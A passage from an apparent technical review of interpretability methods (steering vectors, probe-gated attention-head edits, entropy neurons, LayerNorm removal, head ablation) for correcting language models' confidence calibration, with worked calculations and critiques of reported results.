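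With the joint prompt, the model's accuracy also fell more the further Miao and Ungar shifted its stated confidence, although they give no figures for the loss. Their calibration method therefore steers only in a separate run with the confidence-only prompt, where the model writes no solution that steering could damage.

### Does the confidence vector transfer?

A vector built from MATH also changed stated confidence on other datasets, though much less in Qwen than in Llama or Mistral. On MMLU, increasing α from −0.75 to 0.75 raised mean stated confidence from 3.6 to 76.2 in Llama, from 8.1 to 86.4 in Mistral, and from 58.3 to 68.8 in Qwen. The results were similar on TriviaQA and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

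These experiments show that the direction transfers, but they don't show that calibration does. Setting the right confidence on a new dataset would also require the accuracy probe and the relation between α and stated confidence to transfer. That relation seems to depend on the experimental set-up. At α = 0, Llama's mean confidence on MMLU was 18.7 in the transfer experiment but 48.5 in the main steering experiment. The vector has no effect at α = 0, so some other difference between the two set-ups must have caused the gap of about 30 points.

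Vectors from base models also work in the instruction-tuned versions, though less strongly in Mistral. Confidence changes very unevenly with α. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, mean confidence was still 85.8 at α = −0.25, so almost all of the drop to 39.2 came between −0.25 and −0.50. If the fall is roughly even over that range, a change of 0.05 in α shifts the mean by about 9 points, which makes intermediate levels of confidence hard to set.

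### Choosing a strength for each question

A fixed vector at a fixed strength can leave most of the miscalibration in place. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) built contrastive vectors from ambiguous sentences and clearer rewrites of them. They measured confidence from token probabilities. On AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions, adding the vectors to Llama-3.3-70B reduced a smoothed version of ECE only from 0.543 to 0.458. Answer quality also fell, with the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, dropping from 0.554 to 0.504. Because the vectors encode ambiguity rather than confidence, this is only indirect evidence about fixed confidence vectors.

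Miao and Ungar's method adjusts the strength in three steps:

1. The accuracy probe reads the activation at the end of the solve-only prompt and predicts how often the model would solve the problem. Isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases, corrects this prediction using validation questions. The result is the target confidence c*.
2. On the validation questions, the researchers try every strength from −2.0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1 and record the mean stated confidence at each. Joining these points gives a curve f(α).
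3. For each new question, they invert the curve to find α = f⁻¹(c*) and add that multiple of the confidence vector while the model states its confidence.

Suppose the probe gives a target of 35% for a MATH problem. For the base version of Llama, the published mean confidence is 45.3 with no steering, 37.4 at α = −0.25 and 29.3 at α = −0.50. The target lies between the last two. The share of the distance from 29.3 to 37.4 is

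(35 − 29.3) / (37.4 − 29.3) = 0.70

so the required strength is −0.50 + 0.70 × 0.25, or about −0.32. (The paper uses a smooth curve instead of straight lines, but the idea is the same.) A problem with a target of 80% would need a positive strength of about 0.65, so unlike the method of Ji and colleagues, this one can also correct underconfidence.

The curve describes an average over questions, so steering can miss the target on individual ones. Suppose the model would have stated 65 on this problem, about 20 points above the average. If steering lowers its confidence by the usual 10 points, it will state 55, which is 20 points above the target of 35. The method doesn't correct for this, because it chooses α from the target alone. These errors should be smaller in instruction-tuned models, which state nearly the same number on most questions before steering.

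### How much did calibration improve on MATH?

Miao and Ungar measured calibration only on MATH, using the instruction-tuned models. All values are in percentage points except the Brier score. The mean absolute error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence on a question and its success rate on that question.

| Model | ECE | Change in ECE | Brier score | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
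| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 → 3.7 | 4.0 times lower | 0.084 → 0.024 | 20.2 → 10.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 → 3.3 | 10.6 times lower | 0.159 → 0.021 | 40.0 → 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 → 10.7 | 3.4 times lower | 0.167 → 0.035 | 36.9 → 11.8 |

The paper summarises the improvement as 4 to 7 times, but the improvements in its figures range from 3.4 to 10.6 times. The method also beat SteerConf, which prompts the model with a range of cautious and confident instructions and combines the replies. SteerConf's ECE was 24.3 on Mistral, 19.5 on Qwen, and 46.3 on Llama, which was worse than with no correction.

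The remaining errors differ between models. Llama's mean absolute error is still 10.5 points although its ECE is only 3.7, so it is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, and these errors cancel within bins. Qwen's two figures are almost equal, so most of its errors within a bin are in the same direction. A better strength curve could probably remove much of Qwen's remaining error, while reducing Llama's would require better estimates for individual questions.

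Miao and Ungar don't compare their method with a single steering strength chosen on the validation questions, so ECE can't show how much of the gain comes from adapting to each question. A well-chosen constant confidence would also give a low ECE. The Brier score gives some indirect evidence. It is computed against each question's success rate, so a constant confidence could score no better than the variance of those rates. It could match Llama's 0.024 only if the rates had a standard deviation of about 15 points or less. MATH covers five levels of difficulty, so the actual spread is probably wider, and the steered confidence probably separates easier from harder problems.

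The paper also doesn't report how well single replies are calibrated. For each question, Miao and Ungar compared the mean of 50 stated confidences with the success rate over 50 separate attempts. A mean of 60 could come from 50 replies near 60, or from a mixture of replies near 90 and replies near 20, and a user who asks once sees only one of these replies. The success rate also has sampling error, with a standard error of about 7 points for a problem that the model solves half the time, so even a perfect confidence estimate would have some measured error.

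Steering the model's stated confidence in effect passes the probe's prediction back through the model, so a developer could consider reporting that prediction directly. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe's estimates had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the same model's stated probabilities.

Finally, the model states its confidence without access to a solution, so a user who receives a wrong solution to a problem gets the same confidence as one who receives a right solution. An edit would need information about the answer the model gave in order to assign different confidence in these two cases.

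## Can confidence be lowered only when the answer is wrong?

Li and colleagues look for information about the model's answer in the short text between the answer and the confidence value. Their method, probe-conditioned head intervention, uses a probe there to estimate whether the answer is wrong, and rescales attention heads only if it probably is.

### Why a uniform edit lowers deserved confidence

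When a model reports its confidence as "yes" or "no", the choice depends on the gap between two logits at the readout position:

m = logit("yes") − logit("no")

The model favours "yes" when the gap m is positive. An edit that subtracts the same amount c from every gap therefore flips every "yes" with a gap smaller than c, whether the answer is right or wrong. It can flip the wrong answers and leave the right ones at "yes" only if the right answers already had larger gaps. The AUROC before the edit measures how often a right answer has a larger gap than a wrong one.

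For Qwen3-4B the AUROC was only 66.5%, so the gaps for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. If both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a uniform shift that corrected 82% of the wrong "yes" reports would also damage about 63% of the right ones. Gemma3-4B, the other model Li and colleagues tested, started with a higher AUROC of 76.8%. By the same rough calculation, a uniform shift that corrected 52.5% of its wrong "yes" reports would damage about 17% of the right ones. Real uniform edits, such as the circuit steering of Zhao and colleagues, don't move every gap by exactly the same amount, but the size of the shift doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

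If a model is usually right, a uniform edit mostly affects right answers. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) measured this for a different kind of intervention, which interrupts a model's reasoning with questions. Only 23.3% of the samples were wrong to begin with, so intervening on all of them mostly disturbed correct reasoning. When a probe and an external scoring model decided where to intervene, 51.4% of the selected samples were wrong. Interventions on a fixed schedule changed accuracy more on problems the model had confidently got right than on those it had confidently got wrong.

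### How the probe controls the heads

Li and colleagues gave the models mathematics problems from OpenMathInstruct and required a reply in JSON, a structured text format. The reply has three fields: brief reasoning, a final answer, and "is_confident", which takes "yes" or "no". The same six tokens always separate the answer from the confidence value, and the sixth is the readout position.

The edit runs in a single pass through the network:

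1. A linear probe reads the activation at one of these tokens, at layer 18 in Qwen3-4B or layer 16 in Gemma3-4B. It estimates the probability p that a "yes" would be wrong.
2. A gate sets s = p if p is at least 0.5, and s = 0 otherwise.
3. In the next four layers, the edit multiplies the output z of each attention head k by a factor that depends on s:

z′ₖ = [1 + (gₖ − 1)s] zₖ

Suppose one head has a learned coefficient g of 0.2. When the probe's estimate is 0.9, the edit multiplies the head's output by 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. At an estimate of 0.6 the factor is 0.52, and at 0.4 the gate closes and the head's output is unchanged.

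Li and colleagues first train the probe on right and wrong answers that the model had marked "yes", then freeze it and learn the coefficients. The training objective pushes the logit gap m down on wrong "yes" examples while protecting right ones, so coefficients that suppressed every "yes" would score poorly on it. In both models, the average gap for wrong answers fell sharply during training, while the gap for right answers changed less and stayed on the "yes" side. At Qwen's readout position, 35 of the 128 heads in the four edited layers ended with coefficients that differed from 1 by more than 0.5.

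The probe has to sit near the middle of the network because right and wrong "yes" reports are almost impossible to tell apart in early layers, and the edited layers must come after the probe. Otherwise, the edit would change the activations that the probe reads. This order also works when the edit covers several tokens, because an activation at layer 18 depends only on layers up to 18 at its own and earlier positions, which the edit doesn't change.

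### How selective is the edit?

The table shows results for both models in percentages. "Earlier tokens" means editing the first five tokens jointly without changing the readout position.

| Model and edit | ECE | AUROC | Wrong "yes" corrected | Right "yes" damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no edit | 21.9 | 66.5 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B, steering vector | 21.9 | 66.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, heads at readout | 11.7 | 90.3 | 82.2 | 10.8 |
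| Qwen3-4B, heads at earlier tokens | 9.2 | 91.1 | 63.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemma3-4B, no edit | 26.3 | 76.8 | – | – |
| Gemma3-4B, steering vector | 26.2 | 76.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma3-4B, heads at readout | 16.9 | 81.7 | 52.5 | 11.6 |
| Gemma3-4B, heads at earlier tokens | 23.6 | 82.1 | 9.5 | 0.7 |

In Qwen, the readout edit damaged 10.8% of the correct "yes" reports, compared with roughly 63% for a uniform shift that corrects as many wrong ones. In Gemma, the figures were 11.6% and roughly 17%. Conditioning on the probe therefore helped a lot in Qwen but probably only modestly in Gemma, whose confidence already separated right from wrong answers better than Qwen's did.

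Some of the answers that the readout edit switches from "yes" to "no" would be right. Their share depends on how many "yes" answers were wrong before the edit, which we can estimate from the ECE. Qwen said "yes" on 97.5% of the problems. If it was nearly certain each time, an ECE of 21.9% means that about 22 of every 100 "yes" answers were wrong. The edit would then switch about 18 wrong answers and 8 right ones to "no", so roughly 32% of the new "no" reports would fall on right answers. If Qwen was less certain, more of its "yes" answers must have been wrong, and the share would be lower. With 27 wrong in 100, for example, it would be 26%.

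On the same estimate, about 95% of the answers that still get a "yes" are right, up from 78%. For Gemma, assuming that it also said "yes" to almost everything before the edit, about 39% of the new "no" reports would fall on right answers, and about 84% of the answers that still get a "yes" would be right, up from 74%. A "no" from either edited model is therefore a reason to check the answer rather than discard it.

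### Editing the tokens before the readout

The joint edit of earlier tokens gave Qwen its lowest ECE, although it corrected fewer wrong reports than the readout edit did. By the estimate above, the two edits leave almost the same number of misleading reports per 100. After the readout edit, about 4 wrong answers still have a "yes" and 8 right answers no longer do. After the joint edit, about 8 wrong answers still have a "yes" and about 4 right answers no longer do. The lower ECE must therefore come largely from less extreme probabilities. The choice between the edits depends on whether a missed error is worse than an unnecessary check.

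Most of the effect comes from the tokens closest to the readout. In Qwen, editing the fifth token alone corrected 80.1% of wrong "yes" reports and damaged 10.3% of right ones, while editing the fourth corrected 35.3% and damaged 3.8%. Editing the first or second corrected at most 0.2%.

Li and colleagues suspected that later tokens were undoing the early edits. Those tokens can still attend to the model's reasoning and answer, and may recover the original confidence from them. To test this, the researchers used an attention mask to limit what the confidence-field tokens could attend to after the probe layer, leaving the probe's input unchanged. When these tokens could attend to the original prompt but not the reasoning or the answer, editing the first token corrected 70.2% of wrong reports and editing the second corrected 80.6%. Damage was about 11% in both cases.

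The mask alone corrected only 1.0% and slightly worsened ECE, so it can't account for these gains. It seems to remove a competing source of information. An edit at the first token corrected 28.7% when later processing had access to only the reasoning, and 17.6% when it had access to only the answer. With access to both, the edit corrected only 0.4%.

Masking didn't help at the third token, the fragment "_conf" in the field's name. Even with only the prompt visible, the edit there corrected 0.9% of wrong reports, and all its head coefficients stayed close to 1. The probe also separates right from wrong reports less well at this token than at its neighbours, so the gate gives the training little information about errors.

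Gemma depends much more on the readout position. Editing a single earlier token corrected at most 4.5% of its wrong reports, and the joint edit corrected 9.5%. Hiding everything except the answer raised the joint edit's correction rate to 40.4%, with 6.1% damage, and lowered ECE to 17.3%. It also made the edit a little less discriminating, as AUROC fell from 82.1% to 79.5%. Gemma's probes were weaker at nearly every token, which may explain part of the difference between the models.

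### Why did a steering vector do almost nothing?

For comparison, Li and colleagues replaced the head scaling with a steering vector at the probe layer. The vector points from the average activation for wrong answers marked "yes" to the average for wrong answers marked "no". They scaled it to length 1, multiplied it by strengths from 1 to 8, and reported the best result, shown in the table above.

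The push may have been too small. Activation lengths vary widely between models. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) measured an average length of 267 in a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B but only 9.4 in one of Llama-3.1-8B. A push of length 8 would be 3% of the first and 85% of the second. The same paper found that Gemma-2-9B needed a range of strengths about ten times as wide as the other models did. Li and colleagues did not edit Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B, but they edited other models from the same families. Kumaran and colleagues shifted stated confidence in Gemma 3 27B with pushes of 6% or 15% of an activation's length.

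A fairer baseline would scale the push to the activation, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

Here v̂ has length 1, so α = 0.1 always changes an activation by a vector one tenth as long as the activation itself.

Layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, halfway through the network, may also have been the wrong layer for the confidence vector. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered models toward concepts such as Paris and chose the layer by its effect on concepts held out from the search. In all five Qwen3 models they compared, the best layer was about 80% of the way through the network. Their concepts were unrelated to confidence, so the best depth for a confidence vector could differ.

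The steering vector was also at a disadvantage. Qwen marked very few answers "no", and if it did the same on the training problems, the average for wrong answers marked "no" came from a small sample. The vector also wasn't trained to change the report, whereas the head coefficients were. The comparison therefore shows that head scaling beats one simple vector, not that it beats steering in general. A better test would use a trained vector at a later layer, with the same gate.

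Stronger baselines can also fail. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Yet 29 steering configurations, including several layers and probe-guided directions, left the model's accuracy about the same. The same procedure did change how often the model refused requests, so a faulty implementation probably doesn't explain the failure. On individual questions, the probe's output had no correlation with the effect of steering (r = −0.002), which suggests that using the probe to decide when to steer wouldn't have helped. But correcting an answer is harder than changing a "yes" to a "no", so Liu's result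 doesn't rule out using steering to adjust confidence.

### Does the gain come from the probe or the heads?

Without the probe, the edit would scale the same heads by the same amounts on every question. It might still lower confidence somewhat more on wrong answers, since some heads may carry information about errors that scaling brings out. But the probe alone determines which answers are edited, and a developer could use it without editing any heads, by changing "yes" to "no" whenever p is at least 0.5.

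The readout edit does nothing when the gate is closed, so every report it changed had an estimate of at least 0.5. In Qwen, the probe therefore flagged at least 82.2% of the wrong "yes" reports and at least 10.8% of the right ones. The simple rule would correct at least as many errors as the head edit. It might also change more right reports, because the edit can leave a flagged answer at "yes" if the model's own confidence is strong enough. The head edit would add a lot of selectivity if the probe flagged, say, 25% of right reports, but almost none if it flagged 11%.

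Li and colleagues mainly compare their method with an unedited model, the steering vector and the mask. Comparing it with the probe alone, and with head scaling where s is fixed at 1 for every question, would settle the issue. Until then, the experiments provide stronger evidence that stated confidence can be controlled selectively than that this control needs to act through attention heads.

The results at the first two tokens show that a good probe isn't enough to make an internal edit work. Under the mask, the first-token edit corrected 70.2% of wrong reports, so the probe must have flagged at least that many. Without the mask, the probe read the same activations, but the edit corrected only 0.1%. The edit affected the report only when the mask stopped later tokens from attending to the reasoning and answer.

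A probe can also trigger an attempt to repair the answer instead of an edit to confidence. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which studies multi-step reasoning, when the probe's score crosses a threshold, the model rechecks its work, regenerates the previous step, or samples several continuations and keeps the one whose activations look least like an error. These attempts usually require more computation.

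It is also unclear how much the probe's output depends on the particular answer. The probe uses activations from after the answer, but it could do well by detecting problems that the model tends to get wrong. A researcher could test this by sampling several answers to each problem and checking whether the probe ranks the right ones above the wrong ones. If it doesn't, the method would give right and wrong answers to the same problem similar confidence.

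All of these results come from mathematics problems, one JSON format, a yes-or-no report and two models with about 4 billion parameters. The fixed format matters because it lets the researchers know exactly where to place the probe and the edit. There are no such fixed positions when a model hedges in the middle of a sentence. Each model also needs its own probe, layers, tokens and masks, which Li and colleagues chose using training data, keeping the validation problems for evaluation. They haven't tested whether a probe trained on mathematics would detect errors in history or medicine.

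### Other ways to decide when to edit

Several other methods from 2026 also make the edit depend on the input, but they use different signals to control it. Miao and Ungar vary the edit's strength with the difficulty of the problem, which they predict before the model answers. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) steers a model that answers questions about images, and it needs no trained classifier. It steers when −cos(h, v) exceeds a threshold, meaning that the activation h points too far away from a reference direction v. The threshold varies with the model's uncertainty about the next token.

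*GAPS* (Haider, 2026) applies a separate gate to each neuron. It models the neuron's activation with one normal distribution for desired text and another for undesired text, such as toxic comments. It steers the neuron only if its current value is more likely under the undesired distribution. Pushing a neuron that is already in the desired range would only move it away from the values the model normally uses. GAPS was designed for toxicity and unwanted topics, but the same reasoning could apply to confidence.

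Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, used a gate to make models decline questions that have no supported answer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into many features of which only a few are active at a time. From three features associated with declining and three associated with answering, they built a steering vector v and added it in proportion to a gate g(x) between 0 and 1:

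h′ = h + g(x)v

The gate lets more of the edit through when the features associated with declining to answer are already active. The gated version was selected on validation data for both models tested.

The edit still reduced accuracy on answerable questions. On UNK-VQA, a set of questions about images, LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B declined 50.3% of the unanswerable questions after the edit, up from 33.2%, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 37.5% to 31.5%. Instructing the model to decline when evidence was lacking acted much more like a uniform edit. It declined 93.8% of the unanswerable questions but answered only 6.1% of the answerable ones correctly. The trade-off was better on mathematics, where the edit raised the share of unanswerable problems that Qwen3.5-2B declined from 71.0% to 88.2% and lowered its accuracy on the others by 2.1 points. This kind of gate strengthens doubt that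 the model already represents, so it does little to correct confidence in errors that don't activate the relevant features.

In the experiment most similar to Li and colleagues', the researchers used their own knowledge of the answers to decide when to intervene. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short stories, such as one in which a pencil is in a red, white or blue box and is known not to be in the white one. When asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should answer that it might be. The researchers used transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP block using sparse features, to select 20 features that were more active when the evidence left the answer open and that pushed the model toward "might" or "could".

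The researchers then amplified these features only on stories where the model had wrongly expressed certainty. At 2.5 times their normal activation, the model became suitably uncertain on 32 of 34 errors. At 3 times, it switched to "I don't know" on 30 of 82 errors when the prompt offered that option. Because the researchers picked out the errors themselves, these figures show what an edit could do with a perfect error detector and don't measure damage to right answers.

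Suppressing the 20 leading certainty features left the model as certain as before, while suppressing the uncertainty features removed its hedging completely. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certainty is the model's default, produced by many shared features, and that a small group of uncertainty features can override it. If so, strengthening doubt should work better than trying to remove a source of confidence, at least for verbal hedging.

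The same edit failed when the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5, lowering only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings below 5. Mazzaccara and colleagues attribute this to saturation, because the model gave "5" an average probability of 0.95 on these errors. Saturation is probably not the whole explanation, since Li and colleagues flipped most of the wrong "yes" reports in a version of the same model that said "yes" almost every time. Li and colleagues had trained their coefficients on the report they wanted to change. Mazzaccara and colleagues instead chose features for their effect on "might" and "could", which may be only weakly connected to the rating.

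## Can editing neurons or attention heads correct the probabilities behind an answer?

To correct token-probability confidence without changing the answer, an edit has to bring the logits closer together while keeping the same one highest. Some neurons in a transformer's last layer already do almost exactly this. Researchers have also tried switching off attention heads, which is much riskier because most heads help produce both the answer and the confidence in it.

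### Neurons that shrink every logit

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how a small group of neurons in the last MLP block, called entropy neurons, affects confidence. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so higher entropy means lower confidence. Entropy neurons have unusually large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits. This is odd because training usually penalises large weights, so a neuron that did nothing useful should have lost them.

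Entropy neurons work through the last two steps of the computation. First, a normalisation step (LayerNorm in GPT-2, the similar RMSNorm in Llama) divides the residual vector by a measure of its own size. Then the model multiplies the result by an output matrix to get the logits. Some directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on the logits when multiplied by this matrix. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions in its 768-dimensional residual stream. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions, so their output makes the vector longer while directly adding almost nothing to any logit. The normalisation then shrinks the rest of the vector.

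Let x be the final residual vector, n the neuron's output and uₜ the row of the output matrix for token t. If n is at right angles to x and to every uₜ, then, leaving out the finer details of the normalisation,

logit before = C · (uₜᵀx) / ‖x‖

logit after = C · (uₜᵀx) / √(‖x‖² + ‖n‖²)

where C is a constant. Suppose x has length 3 and n has length 4. The combined vector has length 5, so every logit falls to three fifths of its previous value. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the result might be:

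| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.844 | 2.4 | 0.682 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.114 | 1.2 | 0.205 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.042 | 0.6 | 0.113 |

The model still chooses A, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number can't change their order, but its confidence falls from 84% to 68%. Temperature scaling, a post-hoc method, also multiplies the logits but uses one fixed number for all inputs. An entropy neuron's output varies with the text.

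In a real model the top choice can occasionally change, because the output matrix doesn't completely cancel out these directions and because LayerNorm adds a constant after the division, which doesn't shrink with the rest of the logits. To measure how much of a neuron's effect passes through the normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced its activation with its mean twice, once letting the normalisation's divisor change and once holding it fixed. In GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect on the prediction loss depended on the normalisation. In Pythia and Gemma the share was only 30% to 40%, so editing these neurons would probably disturb the answers more in those models.

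### What entropy neurons do in ordinary text

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small acts as a hedge against confident mistakes. When Stolfo and colleagues kept its activation from rising above the mean, the model's loss fell slightly on tokens it had predicted correctly but rose on tokens where it had been confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B behaved the same way.

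The same neuron lowers the model's confidence especially strongly when text repeats. A model can predict the second copy of a passage with great confidence by looking up what came next the first time. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each followed by an exact copy. Capping the neuron during the second copy reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. For repeated phrases in ordinary web text, the reduction was up to 20%.

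These experiments made the model more confident by suppressing the neuron. To correct overconfidence, a developer would instead raise its activation, and could build a fixed increase on every token into the bias of the last MLP block. According to Stolfo and colleagues, earlier work on GPT-2 found that raising these neurons' activations changes entropy more than raising those of other neurons. But Stolfo and colleagues studied next-token prediction in web text and left question answering to future work. Like other uniform edits, a fixed increase would also lower confidence in right answers.

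Stolfo and colleagues describe a second group, token frequency neurons, which move the model's probabilities toward or away from each token's overall frequency in text. Because these neurons change different logits by different amounts, they can change the top choice more easily, so they are less suitable to edit when the answer has to stay the same.

### Removing the normalisation

If entropy neurons work through the normalisation, removing it should disable them. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, although their main aim was to make the model easier to analyse. They replaced the division in each LayerNorm with division by a fixed average, working in stages and fine-tuning the model between them so that it could adapt. Dividing by a fixed number is the same as multiplying by a constant, so this is a permanent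 change to the weights.

Mean-ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium normally raises the loss, but it had no effect after LayerNorm was removed. The model also became more overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its ECE rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the lower ECE as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) The model still predicted text almost as well, with a validation loss only 0.025 higher than that of a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning and kept its LayerNorm.

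The neurons' effect disappeared, which is strong evidence for the mechanism, but it is less clear how much of the extra overconfidence comes from losing that effect. Baroni and colleagues suspect that other parts of the network also contribute, since attention and MLP blocks now receive inputs of more variable size. Fine-tuning may also have contributed, because it weakened the entropy neurons even in the control model. The published entropy and ECE figures don't separate out its influence, since they compare the edited model with the original rather than with that control.

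### Does confidence change before the last step?

Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, looked for changes in calibration in earlier layers. They used the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream after each layer, as if the model stopped there. This gives an answer and a confidence for every layer.

In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model with layers numbered 0 to 31, accuracy on MMLU began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off at about layer 26. ECE kept rising until about layer 28, then fell over the last three layers while accuracy hardly changed. Joshi and colleagues call this last stage a confidence correction phase and found similar trends in Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The pattern was harder to see on reasoning datasets, where accuracy improved more gradually.

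However, the model never uses the confidences computed at intermediate layers. The output matrix was trained on the final layer's output, and at layer 28 it is applied to a vector that three more layers would normally change. Some of the apparent overconfidence at that layer could therefore come from the measurement.

To turn the observation into an edit, Joshi and colleagues computed the direction in which the last three layers move the residual stream. With Aᵢ as the residual stream after layer i,

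dᵢ = (Aᵢ − Aᵢ₋₁) / ‖Aᵢ − Aᵢ₋₁‖

ĉ = (d₂₉ + d₃₀ + d₃₁) / 3

They then added a small multiple of ĉ to the residual stream. In Phi-2, this lowered ECE without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from the humanities questions in MMLU also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA. But Joshi and colleagues report that the approach didn't work in Mistral or Llama-2, although both seemed to have the same correction phase. The gain in Phi-2 might not depend on this particular direction, because adding a vector can lengthen the residual stream, and the final normalisation then shrinks the logits, as it does for entropy neurons. A random vector of the same length would be a useful control.

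Joshi and colleagues also edited the weights by rebuilding the output matrix without the smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of its singular values. Directions that had barely affected the matrix's output then had no effect on it at all. Accuracy stayed about the same, while ECE rose in some layers and fell in others. They conclude that these directions play only a secondary role in calibration.

This test can't rule out a larger role for entropy neurons, because the edit leaves their mechanism intact. The normalisation comes before the output matrix and still divides by the full length of the residual vector, including whatever the neurons have written into the ignored directions, so the logits shrink as before. To disable the neurons, an edit would have to remove those directions from the residual stream before the normalisation.

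### How CoCHI selects attention heads

Ren and colleagues' method, CoCHI (class-oriented causal head intervention), switches off a few attention heads on every input. It applies to multiple-choice questions.

The method starts with at most 40 sample questions, up to ten from each of four classes. A question's class depends on whether the model answers it correctly and whether the model's confidence is high or low, with 0.5 as the dividing line.

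For each class, CoCHI then estimates what every head contributes, using a technique from Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*. Each head gets a gate g between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. With the model's weights frozen, training adjusts the gates to make the target text more likely. The difficulty is that a gate may end up near 1 because the task needs the head or because the head makes no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore add a term that pushes all gates gently in one direction:

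loss = −Σ ln p(y | x) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(g)

Here y is the target text and σ⁻¹ is the inverse sigmoid function, clipped so that the second term stays small. A positive λ pushes gates open and a negative λ pushes them closed. The researchers train the gates once with each sign, starting from the same initial fit, and compare the results.

| Gate when pushed open | Gate when pushed closed | Role of the head |
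|---|---|---|
| high | high | facilitating: the task needs it |
| low | low | interfering: it harms performance |
| high | low | irrelevant: it makes little difference |

Ren and colleagues use the model's own answer as the target text, even when it is wrong, so a facilitating head for confident errors is one the model depends on to reproduce those errors. CoCHI combines these heads with every head that is not facilitating for confident right answers. It then ranks them by the larger of each head's two gate values and switches off the top k.

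Ren and colleagues recommend removing 6 to 8 attention heads (k) in the main text, but their appendix gives a k of 10 for Llama-3.1-8B and 8 for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The efficiency results support the appendix, since the stored mask takes 40 bytes, the size of ten four-byte numbers. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so the mask removes about 1% of them.

### Does the selection find the right heads?

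Combining the two sets undermines the aim of singling out heads that cause overconfident errors. Right and wrong answers probably rely on many of the same heads, because for both the model has to read the question, compare the options and produce a letter. If they relied on exactly the same heads, the first set would contain those heads, the second would contain all the others, and the combined set would contain every head in the model.

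The choice therefore rests mainly on the ranking, which has two problems. A head ranks highly if either of its gates is high, so heads whose gates close in both fits, which Nam and colleagues call interfering, come last even though they look like the best candidates for removal. Many heads may also be nearly tied for first, because the term that pushes the gates stops acting once a gate reaches about 0.98.

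A more selective method would keep only heads that confident errors need and confident right answers don't. Nam and colleagues offer a way to look for them. Their contrastive version trains one set of gates to preserve performance on one dataset while destroying it on another:

contrastive loss = loss on the data to retain − loss on the data to forget

They used it to separate two ways of telling Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct what to do, by examples or by an instruction. In one test, with gates fitted on five other tasks, accuracy at forming plurals fell only from 98% to 92% when the model was given examples, but from 98% to zero when it was given an instruction. The separation was less clean in the other direction, where accuracy on the format they meant to keep fell from 98% to 21%. A researcher could try the same approach with confident right answers as the data to retain and confident errors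 as the data to forget. This might fail if both depend on the same heads.

The gates also vary from one fit to the next. Nam and colleagues fitted gates for Llama-3.1-8B ten times on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, using different random seeds. About 60% of heads were facilitating in at least one fit, but only 19% were facilitating in all ten. They conclude that several sets of heads can perform the same function, so a head's role depends on which others are active. A second run of CoCHI might therefore select a different ten heads.

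### How large are the gains?

The table compares CoCHI with temperature scaling for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. Temperature scaling doesn't change which option has the highest probability, so its accuracy is the same as the unedited model's. The figures after ± are the reported spreads between runs.

| Score | Temperature scaling | CoCHI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.601 ± 0.006 | 0.612 ± 0.063 |
| ECE | 0.057 ± 0.004 | 0.049 ± 0.009 |
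| NLL | 0.521 ± 0.014 | 0.517 ± 0.024 |
| Brier score | 0.194 ± 0.007 | 0.174 ± 0.001 |

Only the improvement in the Brier score is clearly larger than CoCHI's variation between runs. The differences in accuracy, ECE and NLL are all smaller than that variation. The six-point spread in accuracy may be a misprint, because it is surprising for accuracy to vary that much while the Brier score hardly varies.

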